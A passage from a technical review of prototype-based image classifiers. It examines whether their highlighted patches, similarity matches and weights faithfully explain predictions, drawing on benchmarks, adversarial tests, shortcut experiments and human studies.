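ProtoPNet's box also depends on the assumption that a position in the grid matches the same relative position in the photograph. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) gives a small counterexample. The example network has two convolutional layers, each with one 3 by 3 filter whose only non-zero weight is in the top-left corner. Each layer shifts every value one step down and to the right, and the second also keeps only every other position, which reduces a 3 by 3 image to a 2 by 2 grid. If only the top-left pixel is on, only the bottom-right cell of the grid is active. The enlarged map then highlights the bottom-right corner of the image, where no pixel had any effect.

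A trained network is unlikely to move everything that far, but nothing in ProtoPNet's training prevents smaller shifts. Wolf and colleagues also found that the enlarged maps violate three standard requirements for importance values: a pixel with no effect should get a value of zero, a pixel that changes the score should get a nonzero value, and the values should add up to the quantity they explain. They proposed using Shapley values instead, which average a pixel's effect on the distance over every order in which pixels could be added to a blank image. Computing these exactly takes too long for a photograph, so they approximated them.

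The rule for drawing the box adds another error. If two cells in opposite corners have almost equal scores, both can fall in the top 5%. The smallest rectangle around them then covers most of the photograph, even though the network used only the higher score. Carmichael and colleagues point out that enlarging the map also makes it look more precise than it is. It turns 49 scores into 50,176 pixel values, and a non-expert may believe that the network assessed each pixel.

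### Deleting the displayed pixels

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested whether the highlighted pixels affect the similarity score. They blacked out the most highlighted pixels, up to 2% of the photograph, and recorded the share of the score that remained at the matching position. A share near 1 means the highlighted pixels hardly affected the score.

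They compared the enlarged map with two methods that trace the score back through the network. SmoothGrad measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the score, averaged over several noisy copies of the photograph. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn, working back to the pixels. The table gives the share of the score that remained, averaged over test photographs, with a ResNet-50 backbone.

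| Network and photographs | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged map was only slightly better than choosing pixels at random. It did best on the cropped bird images, probably because the bird fills most of the picture, so a misplaced highlight still tends to land on it.

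A misplaced box can also make a network look worse than it is. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted how many displayed patches had less than 5% of their area on the bird. With the enlarged map, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs fell below that threshold. With PRP, 0.5% of each did. The boxes from the enlarged map would have misled users into thinking that the network recognised birds by the branches they sit on.

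The experiment also showed that a large receptive field can exaggerate the problem. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, deleting less than 2% of a prototype's source photograph, chosen by PRP, removed 80% of the score on average. For ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19, the same drop required deleting about 7%. These figures may be too low for new photographs, because a prototype's distance to its source is zero, and ProtoPNet's score falls most steeply at that point. Deleting a few pixels can also break a match even if those pixels alone could not produce it.

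### Making the receptive field smaller

Carmichael and colleagues changed both the display and the network. Their display marks the exact receptive field of the best-matching position. For a full heat map, each pixel gets the highest score of any position whose receptive field includes it. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the receptive field would often cover the entire photograph, so marking it would be accurate but useless. Their network, PixPNet, therefore takes its latent vectors from an earlier layer or a shallower backbone. For example, each position after the fourth pooling layer of VGG-13 depends on at most 76 by 76 pixels.

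They tested each map by starting from random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the map. The last two columns show how much of the photograph they had to restore to recover the prototype's original score.

| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy on birds | Pixels needed, exact map | Pixels needed, enlarged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
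| VGG-19, fourth pooling | 22.8% | 77.1% | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

With a ResNeXt backbone and a receptive field of 100%, accuracy was 81.8%, which is 6.5 points higher than with the smallest field in the table. Comparisons with earlier networks are less reliable, because Carmichael and colleagues found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors used accuracy on the test photographs to guide training. They avoided doing this in their own work.

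*This actually looks like that* (2024) also limits the receptive field, using a backbone called BagNet. In both designs, pixels outside the marked area can't affect the match. But the marked area may still contain a head, part of a wing and some sky, and the map doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Changing only the pixels outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) took the highest-scoring prototype for each test photograph of a bird and drew a box around the top 10% of the prototype's enlarged map. They altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the prototype's score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, it would not change.

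They measured the effect in several ways. The shift in location is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them, so sliding a box sideways by 14% of its width gives a shift of about 25%. The drop in activation is the fall in the prototype's score as a share of its original value. The change in rank is how many more prototypes of other species now score higher than this one. The table gives averages over three training runs with a ResNet-34 backbone, for each original network and the version that Sacha and colleagues repaired.

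| Network | Shift in location | Drop in activation | Change in rank | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet, repaired | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
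| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% | 78.0% |

The claim that the highlighted patch is what the network used failed to some degree in all four original networks. With a VGG-16 backbone, ProtoPNet's activation dropped by only 7.0%, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to that backbone's smaller receptive field.

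They suggest that TesNet did well because it scores patches with a dot product. Removing its special training losses made little difference. But drops in activation are hard to compare across similarity functions. ProtoPNet's score falls by about a quarter when the squared distance rises from 0.01 to 0.03, so a small movement in latent space causes a large drop. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, and its fall differed much less between the two networks (5.8 points for TesNet and 8.2 for ProtoPNet).

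The repair combines an alignment loss with masking. The alignment loss penalises any difference between a training photograph's similarity map and the map the network produces when everything outside the box is blanked out. This requires a second pass through the network for each photograph, which increases training time by about 40%. Masking covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training photographs, and adds almost no training time.

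Masking alone reduced ProtoPNet's drop in activation from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy on unaltered photographs to 78.6%. Adding a strong alignment loss reduced the drop to 1.7%, but accuracy fell back to 76.5%. The best version of TesNet used masking alone, and ProtoPool barely improved with either method.

The test searches for harmful changes to the pixels outside the box, so it shows how much those pixels can affect the score rather than how much they usually do. The search may also miss worse changes. A low result after the repair is therefore good evidence that the box is more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that the pixels outside it have no effect.

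### What a part's vector contains in a transformer

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the vectors for one part of an object describe only that part. They used pretrained vision transformers and divided each bird into parts such as the head and wings. They trained a linear classifier on each part's vector to predict attributes of every part, such as the colour of the wings. If each vector describes only its own part, the head's vector should predict the head's attributes much better than the wing's vector does.

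A small difference between the two would not prove that information had leaked, because a bird's head and wings often have related colours. Aniraj and colleagues therefore obtained the vectors in two ways. With late masking, which most part-based explanations use, the transformer processes the whole photograph and the researchers then average the vectors at the part's position. With early masking, the part's patches can attend only to one another, so no information can leak in from the rest of the photograph.

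The table gives the advantage of the right part over the wrong parts in average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1. CelebA is a collection of face photographs.

| Backbone | Birds, late | Birds, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

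With late masking, the wrong part was almost as informative as the right one. The paper calls this metonymy, after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. The effect is clearest for faces, where attributes such as a hat and a smile have little to do with each other.

Aniraj and colleagues also tested their method on chest X-rays, using a transformer trained on such images. They measured how often the part that most strongly indicated a disease overlapped at all with the area radiologists had marked. The average rate over ten findings was 53% with late masking and 62% with early masking. The rate rose from 58% to 76% when they trained a complete two-stage system, which first finds the parts and then processes each one separately. It fell to 28% when they allowed even weak connections between the parts. The second stage roughly doubles the computation.

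These experiments show what a vector contains. A classifier might still ignore the information from elsewhere, so its decisions have to be tested directly.

### Encoding each region alone

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, did this with what they call an isolation audit. They take the regions that make up a classifier's explanation and pass each one through the transformer without the other patches. The classifier then combines the results by its usual rule. If the regions contain the evidence that the explanation attributes to them, most of the accuracy should remain.

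They audited ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer, ProtoViT and three other networks. The other three are PDiscoFormer, which learns to divide objects into parts; a network by Zhu and colleagues, which builds its prototypes from the features of a pretrained transformer; and SOP, which encodes groups of patches separately by design. The last row is IsoPartFormer, which Tomczyk and colleagues built to pass the audit. All numbers are for the bird photographs.

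| Network | Normal accuracy | Regions alone | Regions alone, retrained | Evidence left after removing the region | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 83.7% | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 82.5% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% | 0.34 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 85.6% | 0.23 |
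| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 11.6% | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% (with full attention) | – | 91.9% | 5.9% | 0.94 |

For the fifth column, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced a region's pixels with the photograph's average colour and measured how much evidence the network still assigned to that region. When the pixels were replaced with average colour, blurring or noise, the first five networks kept between 62% and 108% of the original evidence. A figure above 100% means that the network assigned more evidence to the region after its details were removed. The vectors at that position still received information from the rest of the bird through attention.

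The rank correlation compares how much the explanation says each region contributed with the effect of removing that region. A value of 1 means that the explanation ranks the regions correctly, and 0 means that its ranking is no better than chance. The existing networks scored at most 0.34, so their explanations would often be wrong about which region mattered most.

Part of the loss in accuracy could have another cause. These networks learned from whole photographs, and a fragment is an unusual input. Several controls address this:

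- Passing all the patches through as a single region reproduced ProtoViT's normal accuracy, and came within about a point of it for the other prototype and part-based networks.
- Merging ProtoPNet's regions gave 83.5% with one region, 72.9% with three and 59.1% with five, so accuracy fell steadily as less information could pass between regions.
- Retraining the last four blocks and the final layers on isolated regions recovered only part of the loss for most networks, although PDiscoFormer came within four points of its normal accuracy.
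- SOP, which already encodes its groups separately, lost only five points and improved when retrained.

SOP's result does not make its explanations local. Its groups of patches overlap almost completely, so removing the others takes away few of a group's own pixels.

ProtoViT's accuracy fell to 0.7% partly because its regions are small, together covering only 16% of the photograph. Even when Tomczyk and colleagues encoded all of them together, accuracy was only 22.3%. When they replaced ProtoViT's regions with the larger parts from IsoPartFormer and retrained it, accuracy rose from 15.4% to 44.8%. For a released version trained on cropped birds, the same change raised accuracy from 19.9% to 68.6%, which is 18 points below normal. ProtoViT therefore depends on information outside its displayed regions, but less than the fall to 0.7% suggests. Tomczyk and colleagues warn against reading the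 loss in accuracy as the share of the decision that comes from outside the regions.

The most striking case is the network by Zhu and colleagues with a larger backbone. On 300 test photographs, it was 9.3% accurate when only the patches it classed as foreground were encoded, and 90.0% accurate when only those it classed as background were. With the smaller backbone, the figures were 88.3% and 2.7%. The larger network's explanation assigned the evidence to the foreground, but its background patches alone were usually enough to identify the species. It is unclear from these figures whether those patches contained scenery or parts of the bird that the network had misclassified.

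The audit covers only transformers. Its ProtoPNet uses a small transformer backbone, so the fall to 42.6% doesn't apply to the 2018 convolutional version. Tomczyk and colleagues designed the audit, trained the competing networks and built the network that passes it.

### A network built from isolated parts

IsoPartFormer first separates the bird from the background and divides it into up to six parts, without using any labels for parts. Each part goes through the transformer alone. Every pair of parts also goes through the last few blocks together, so the network can use combinations such as a dark head with a pale breast. The logit for class c is

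z_c = Σ_k s·w_k·(cos(f_k, P_ck) − 1) + Σ_uv (s′/N)·(cos(f_uv, Q_c,uv) − 1).

Here f_k is the vector for part k, P_ck is the prototype of that part for class c, and w_k is the share of the bird that the part covers. The second sum does the same for the N pairs, with prototypes Q. The scales s and s′ are learned. A perfect match adds zero, and a poorer match lowers the logit. If a wing covers 20% of the bird and has a cosine of 0.9 with one species' prototype and 0.6 with another's, it contributes −0.02s to the first logit and −0.08s to the second, which puts the first species ahead by 0.06s.

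Each term depends only on the pixels of its own part or pair of parts, so once the parts are fixed, the design guarantees that the term's evidence comes from the highlighted region. Isolating the parts lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars, compared with the same network with full attention. Including the steps that find the parts, the largest version needs 3.5 times the computation of an ordinary pass through its backbone.

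The comparison with full attention is also the clearest evidence that isolation makes the difference, because both versions use the same parts, prototypes and training losses. When Tomczyk and colleagues removed a part's pixels, the rank correlation was 0.90 with isolation and 0.31 without it. (The 0.94 in the table comes from removing the part's patches from the input.) They also replaced single parts with the same part of a bird from another species. They could predict the isolated network's decision from the original explanation and the new part's term in all 1,040 cases, compared with 84.4% with full attention.

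The guarantee does not cover the step that finds the parts, which uses the whole photograph. When the researchers removed a part's pixels and let the network find the parts again, the rank correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Pasting in the background of another photograph changed 21.5% of the predictions, mostly because it moved the crop and the outline of the bird. Pixels outside a part can therefore affect its term by changing where the part begins and ends.

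The prototypes are learned vectors, but the user sees the training parts closest to them, so the explanation shows only approximately what the network used. It also doesn't show how the network processes the pixels within a part. A part contains about 13,000 pixels on average, and the transformer reduces them to one vector through 40 blocks. In one example, IsoPartFormer mistook a common tern for an elegant tern, and more than half of the evidence came from the body. The explanation correctly locates that evidence, but it doesn't show whether the body's colour, texture or outline caused the mistake.

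## Whether what the network finds alike looks alike to people

A box can mark exactly the pixels that produced a match without showing the user why they matched. The user sees two patches, notices something they share, such as a red crown, and assumes the network responded to it too. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that a pair of similar patches explains a decision only to someone who finds them similar for the same reasons as the network. They tested whether patches that are close for the network look alike to people, and whether the reverse holds.

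### Matching a head prototype to a stomach

The first experiment starts with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that the network finds in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. An optimisation procedure then alters the photograph in 40 small steps to raise the prototype's similarity at a chosen position and lower it at the original one. No colour value may change by more than 8/255, about 3% of its range, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, the head prototype then matches the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had before. The network still classified all the published examples correctly, so users could not have detected the problem from its classifications.

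Hoffmann and colleagues also counted how often the attack worked on 200 correctly classified photographs. They tried it on each photograph's five highest-scoring prototypes and counted a success if at least one came to match another position better than its original one. They then repeated the test on networks given adversarial training, in which a network learns from photographs altered to fool it.

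| Backbone | Training | Accuracy on birds | Photographs where the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training made the explanations much harder to manipulate, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The count can overstate the attack's success, because the new position could be right next to the old one or on a part that looks similar. The evidence that a head can be made to match a stomach consists of worked examples.

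Crafted noise fools most image classifiers, and Hoffmann and colleagues don't find this result very surprising. When they used noise of the same size to change the predicted class instead, the accuracy of the ordinarily trained networks fell to zero. The experiment shows that things close in latent space don't always look alike, but not how often unaltered photographs produce such matches.

### Compression as a hidden clue

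In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed their training photographs to 20% JPEG quality. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding detail, and it leaves faint traces in the picture. A similar difference between species could arise without an attacker if a dataset combined photographs from several sources.

On compressed test photographs of those 100 species, the network matched prototypes to patches that a person would also find similar. On the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to people, the scores of those prototypes fell sharply but not all by the same proportion, so the highest-scoring prototypes often changed.

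The scores come from a few worked examples, but accuracy was measured on the whole test set. With a ResNet-18 backbone, it fell from 80.2% to 44.8% when the test photographs of the 100 species were left uncompressed. Those species make up only about half of the test photographs, so accuracy on them must have fallen by about 71 percentage points. The network had learned to recognise them partly by their compression, but its explanations showed heads and wings.

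The same thing could happen in a hospital. Suppose one clinic treats most of the cancer patients and stores its scans in compressed form. A network could learn to associate compression with cancer, and its explanation would still show a tumour beside a stored tumour. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the typical noise in MRI and ultrasound images could have similar effects, though they didn't test this. They consider medical images the more serious case because people can easily tell a stomach from a head but are worse at spotting a bad match between two scans.

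When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training photographs, regardless of species, the scores became much steadier, though not completely steady. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was at most 1.9 points lower than with ordinary training. But this remedy requires the developer to know which clue to remove. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

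Schlinge and colleagues later applied several mild changes to images at once, including a 12.5% increase in brightness, contrast and saturation, a little noise and blur, and JPEG compression at 90% quality. They compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, all trained on photographs with varied colour and brightness. PIP-Net's prototypes changed least in both strength and position. ProtoPNet was more sensitive on general animal photographs than on birds or cars. They infer that ProtoPNet relies on simpler features when the classes are easier to tell apart.

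### A false explanation or a misread one

In both experiments, the network did compute the scores it displayed. So one could say that the explanation is true and the user has misread it, as with the head and the branch that shared a latent point.

This defence reduces the explanation to a statement about distances, which is of little use because users can't see the latent space and rely on the pictures to learn what the vectors stand for. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore require an explanation both to match the model's internal reasoning and to be simple to understand. The JPEG explanations fail that standard because they don't show that compression mattered.

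Such explanations seem true but incomplete. They show which example the network compared with the photograph and roughly where it found a match, but users have to guess which property the two patches share. A more precise box can't fix this, so either the explanation has to name the property or the network has to learn a space in which close patches look alike.

### Naming the shared property

One way to find the property responsible is to change one candidate at a time and measure the similarity again. According to Schlinge and colleagues, a 2020 study by Nauta and others changed colour and lighting to investigate why a network scores a prototype and a patch as similar. Suppose that a match scores 6.0, and that the score falls to 2.5 when the patch's hue is shifted but only to 5.8 when its contrast is reduced. We could then explain the match as mainly due to colour. This method can only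 identify properties that someone thought to test. Testing only hue, contrast and saturation would have missed the compression in the JPEG experiment.

LucidPPN, a prototype network from 2025, instead tries to separate colour from shape inside the network. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues point out in *OPAL* (2026) that LucidPPN depends on a second model to find the object's parts first.

PIP-Net instead tries to change the space itself. Nauta and colleagues suspect that latent and visible similarity differ because earlier networks only encourage photographs of the same class to share prototypes. They illustrate this with clip art of two children, who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. A network trained to use few prototypes could map the sun and the dog to the same latent point and represent both with one prototype. It would classify every picture correctly,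 even though a sun and a dog don't look alike to people.

This is why PIP-Net first trains without labels on pairs of altered copies of the same image. Nauta and colleagues chose alterations that leave the copies looking similar to people, so the training relies partly on human judgement.

This mainly helps with one direction of the claim, that patches which look alike to people should be close for the network. The network can still treat a sun and a dog as alike, because the loss for those patches is zero if both copies of the sun and both copies of the dog go to channel 1. The penalty for unused channels makes such sharing less likely but doesn't rule it out. Whether the channels correspond to things people would group together therefore has to be measured.

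### Whether a prototype keeps to one part of the bird

In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed two scores that use the part locations marked in the bird photographs. Consistency measures whether a prototype keeps matching the same part in different test photographs of its species. Stability measures whether it still matches that part after the photograph is slightly altered, for example with random noise. For prototype j, let q_j(k) be the share of these photographs in which its match contains part k, and let part_j(x) be what it matches in photograph x. With M prototypes and a cut-off t, the scores have the form

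consistency = (1/M) Σ_j [max_k q_j(k) ≥ t],

stability = (1/M) Σ_j (share of photographs x with part_j(x) = part_j(x + noise)),

where the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a cut-off of 80%, a prototype that matches the head in 85 of 100 photographs counts as fully consistent, and one that does so in 75 counts as not consistent at all.

Carretero and colleagues collected scores for six earlier networks and added their own, OPAL. The table gives both scores as percentages.

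| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |

PIP-Net's high stability fits its training on altered copies. Its consistency is better than ProtoPNet's but well below LucidPPN's, which suggests that this training improves stability more than it helps keep a channel on one part of the bird. LucidPPN has an advantage in consistency because it uses a part-finding model that helps tie its prototypes to specific parts.

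These scores are only comparable within one paper. ProtoPNet's consistency is 28.3% in this table, but Tomczyk and colleagues report 2.5% and Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, report 56.0%. Some of the difference probably comes from the backbones and the cropping. Tomczyk and colleagues used a small transformer, while Jia and colleagues used convolutional backbones and cropped the photographs to the bird. Both papers report the highest scores for the networks they introduce. IsoPartFormer, from Tomczyk and colleagues, has a consistency of 67.8% and a stability of 93.4%, and the network from Jia and colleagues has 76.8% and 49.2%.

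Both scores also test likeness only indirectly. A prototype for yellow feathers that matches a yellow breast in one photograph and a yellow wing in the next would have low consistency, although people would see the likeness at once. But a network that had learned to rely on JPEG compression could have high consistency if its head prototypes always matched heads. The stability score uses random noise, which is a much milder test than noise designed to move a match, so a high score doesn't mean that a prototype's match would stay in place under the attack that moved one from head to stomach.

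### Prototypes that repeat one another

A user shown ten matching patches may count the same evidence several times, because several prototypes can respond to the same feature. Researchers call this prototype collapse. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) show that six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for one species matched nearly the same wing pattern. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten matched the background.

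Lin and Wright measure the problem with two scores between 0 and 1. Coverage is high if most prototypes match some part of the bird and most parts have a prototype. Diversity is

1 − (redundancy + imbalance) / 2,

where redundancy is the overlap between prototypes that match the same part, and imbalance measures how unevenly the prototypes are spread over the parts. Their own network, DAPL, processes each photograph with ten attention heads, which are separate sets of weights for combining information from different positions. Each of a species' ten prototypes is compared with the output of only one head.

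| Network | Accuracy on birds | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| PixPNet | 76.7% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 81.6% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL, trained with bird outlines | 81.7% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

Separate attention heads improved diversity, but penalising matches outside the bird's outline improved it more. That penalty requires an outline for every training photograph. DAPL's attention heads let information from the whole photograph reach each position, which weakens any claim about which part of the photograph the evidence came from.

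Jia and colleagues offer an explanation for why prototypes collapse. Late in training, a classifier's latent vectors for each class tend to gather around their average, an effect called neural collapse. If every patch from a species ended up at the same point, the training losses would pull all of that species' prototypes there too. Real networks don't collapse this completely, since a ProtoPNet with both wing and background prototypes for the goldfinch still separates the two. But the argument explains why training a network to classify well tends to make its prototypes less varied.

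Earlier networks discouraged collapse by adding a penalty to the loss, which the classification error can outweigh. Jia and colleagues impose a strict constraint instead. The prototypes of each class must have length 1 and be at right angles to one another, so no two of them can become the same. The logit for class c is

z_c = Σ_k σ_ck · max (u_ck · f)²,

where u_ck is a prototype, σ_ck is its learned strength and the maximum is over the latent vectors f at all positions in the photograph. Training can reduce a strength to zero, which removes the prototype. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the network classified 88.4% of the birds correctly. Without the constraint, accuracy fell to 85.2% and consistency fell from 76.8% to 65.0%.

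Prototypes at right angles to each other can still match the same part of the bird. A patch at (1,1) scores 1 against both (1,0) and (0,1), so it can be the best match for both. Jia and colleagues therefore add a penalty for overlapping similarity maps. Squaring causes another problem for the claim of likeness. A patch at (−1,0) gets the same score as one at (1,0), so the explanation can show two patches with opposite latent vectors as equally good matches for the same prototype.

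OPAL directly tests whether right angles are enough. It gives each of the 200 species five coordinates of its own, and these 1,000 fixed axes serve as the prototypes. At each position in the photograph, a softmax makes the 1,000 channels compete, much as in PIP-Net. The network then takes each channel's highest value, scales the resulting vector to length 1 and chooses the species whose five coordinates best fit that vector, as measured by the cosine. The cosine is 1 if all five are equally active and no others are. If only one is active, it is 1/√5, or about 0.45, so training rewards the network for using all five.

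To measure collapse, Carretero and colleagues count the different positions where a species' five prototypes have their highest values:

collapse = 1 − (number of different positions − 1) / (5 − 1).

If the five prototypes peak at only two positions, the score is 0.75. On the bird photographs, the average was 0.02 for the full network but 0.77 without the softmax, although the axes were at right angles in both versions. So the competition between channels, rather than the geometry alone, prevented most of the collapse. But the score is lenient, because it counts two prototypes on neighbouring patches of the same wing as different.

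Accuracy is a poor guide to these problems. When Carretero and colleagues removed both the softmax and the step that takes each channel's highest value, accuracy on birds fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but the prototypes' consistency fell from 50.5% to 40.3% and their stability from 75.9% to 65.1%.

### Whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones

None of these scores involves asking people anything. Jia and colleagues did ask 50 participants to judge explanations on how distinct the parts were, whether there was enough evidence and whether it was free of clutter. The participants preferred the new network to ProtoPNet and TesNet. But these ratings measure how plausible people find an explanation, not whether it helps them notice a wrong answer.

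Tomczyk and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people with a task. They adapted HIVE, a framework Kim and colleagues published in 2022 for evaluating visual explanations with people. The 33 participants in their pilot study didn't need to know anything about birds. Each participant saw explanations from IsoPartFormer, ProtoViT, PDiscoFormer and Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most influence an ordinary classifier's answer. Each participant completed three trials per method in each of two tasks, which gave 99 responses per method and task.

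In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation, but not the name of the predicted species, and judged whether the model was right. About half of the predictions were wrong. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct predictions that participants accepted and the share of wrong predictions they rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Balanced accuracy (95% interval) |
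|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 43% | 64.6% (56–73) |
| ProtoViT | 65% | 56% | 54.7% (45–65) |
| IsoPartFormer | 66% | 59% | 53.4% (44–63) |
| PDiscoFormer | 78% | 76% | 50.8% (41–60) |

With all three part-based networks, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, and their balanced accuracy was not clearly better than guessing. Only Grad-CAM's interval for balanced accuracy lies entirely above 50%. IsoPartFormer's explanations were by far the most accurate about which region mattered, but that accuracy didn't help participants notice the network's mistakes. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can still look reasonable, especially to someone who doesn't know which features distinguish two species of tern.

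In the distinction task, participants saw four explanations of the same photograph, each giving the model's evidence for a different species, and chose the one they thought belonged to the true species. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column gives the share of trials in which the participant chose the species the model had predicted, whether or not that prediction was correct.

| Explanation | True species, all trials | True species, model right | True species, model wrong | Model's prediction |
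|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 49.0% | 32.0% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.0% | 24.5% | 46.5% |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 57.1% | 30.0% | 51.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% | 33.3% |

Here IsoPartFormer did best, but only its lead over PDiscoFormer was statistically significant (p = 0.02, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Its explanations helped participants predict the model's answer more than find the right one. When the model was wrong, participants picked the true species in 30% of trials, not much more often than by guessing. This would be expected if the explanations accurately conveyed the model's choice and participants had no knowledge of their own to check it against.

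Participants were also more confident when they were right. With IsoPartFormer, their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 4 was 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones, the largest difference of the four methods. With PDiscoFormer, however, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

The study is small, and Tomczyk and colleagues, who built IsoPartFormer, are running a larger one. The four methods explain different models that make different mistakes, so some of the differences in results may come from the models and not from how the methods present evidence. The results also may not apply to experts. A birdwatcher or a radiologist might reject a match that looks fine to a novice, but because they know what a head or a tumour should look like, they may also be quicker to assume that the network saw the same thing.

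## Whether the closest prototypes decide the answer

Even if a box marks the right pixels and the match makes sense to people, the match may have little influence on the network's answer. Most prototype networks multiply each similarity score by a weight and add up the results for each class. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to a crow prototype with a weight of 1, and 0.4 to a raven prototype with a weight of 3. The crow class scores 0.9 and the raven class scores 1.2, so the network classifies the photograph as a raven even though it is more similar to the crow prototype.

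Researchers often take it for granted that the closest prototypes decide the answer. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, propose a benchmark for prototype explanations that leaves out completeness because they consider the explanation equivalent to the model. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) argues that prototype matches entirely determine its predictions, since the last layer receives no other input. Both arguments hold for a full list of prototypes, scores and weights. But users usually see only the few prototypes with the highest similarity, and those may not be the ones that determined the answer.

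### How weights change the ranking

Saralajew and colleagues found very uneven weights in a PIP-Net trained on the bird photographs. The average weight was 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. At those weights, a blue jay channel with a score of 0.6 adds 8.5 points, while a green jay channel with a score of 0.9 adds 7.8.

In one test photograph of a fish crow, the best match was a feather pattern that correctly pointed to a crow. A hooked beak matched less well but had a larger weight, and PIP-Net classified the bird as a common raven. PIP-Net also confused two tanager species with similar heads but differently coloured wings, because their shared head channel had a larger weight for one of them. Saralajew and colleagues don't report how often the weights overturn the ranking, so these examples don't show that the problem is common. Text classifiers that explain their answers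 with similar examples can have the same problem.

A classifier should be able to weight prototypes unequally, because a hooked beak may be better evidence than a patch of feathers. The explanation is misleading when it ranks matches by similarity alone, and the simplest correction is to show how many points each prototype added. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) describes a network that suits this kind of explanation, because it has no bias or negative weights, and each logit is exactly the sum of its prototypes' contributions. Its weights have no upper limit, though, so the largest contributions can still come from poor matches.

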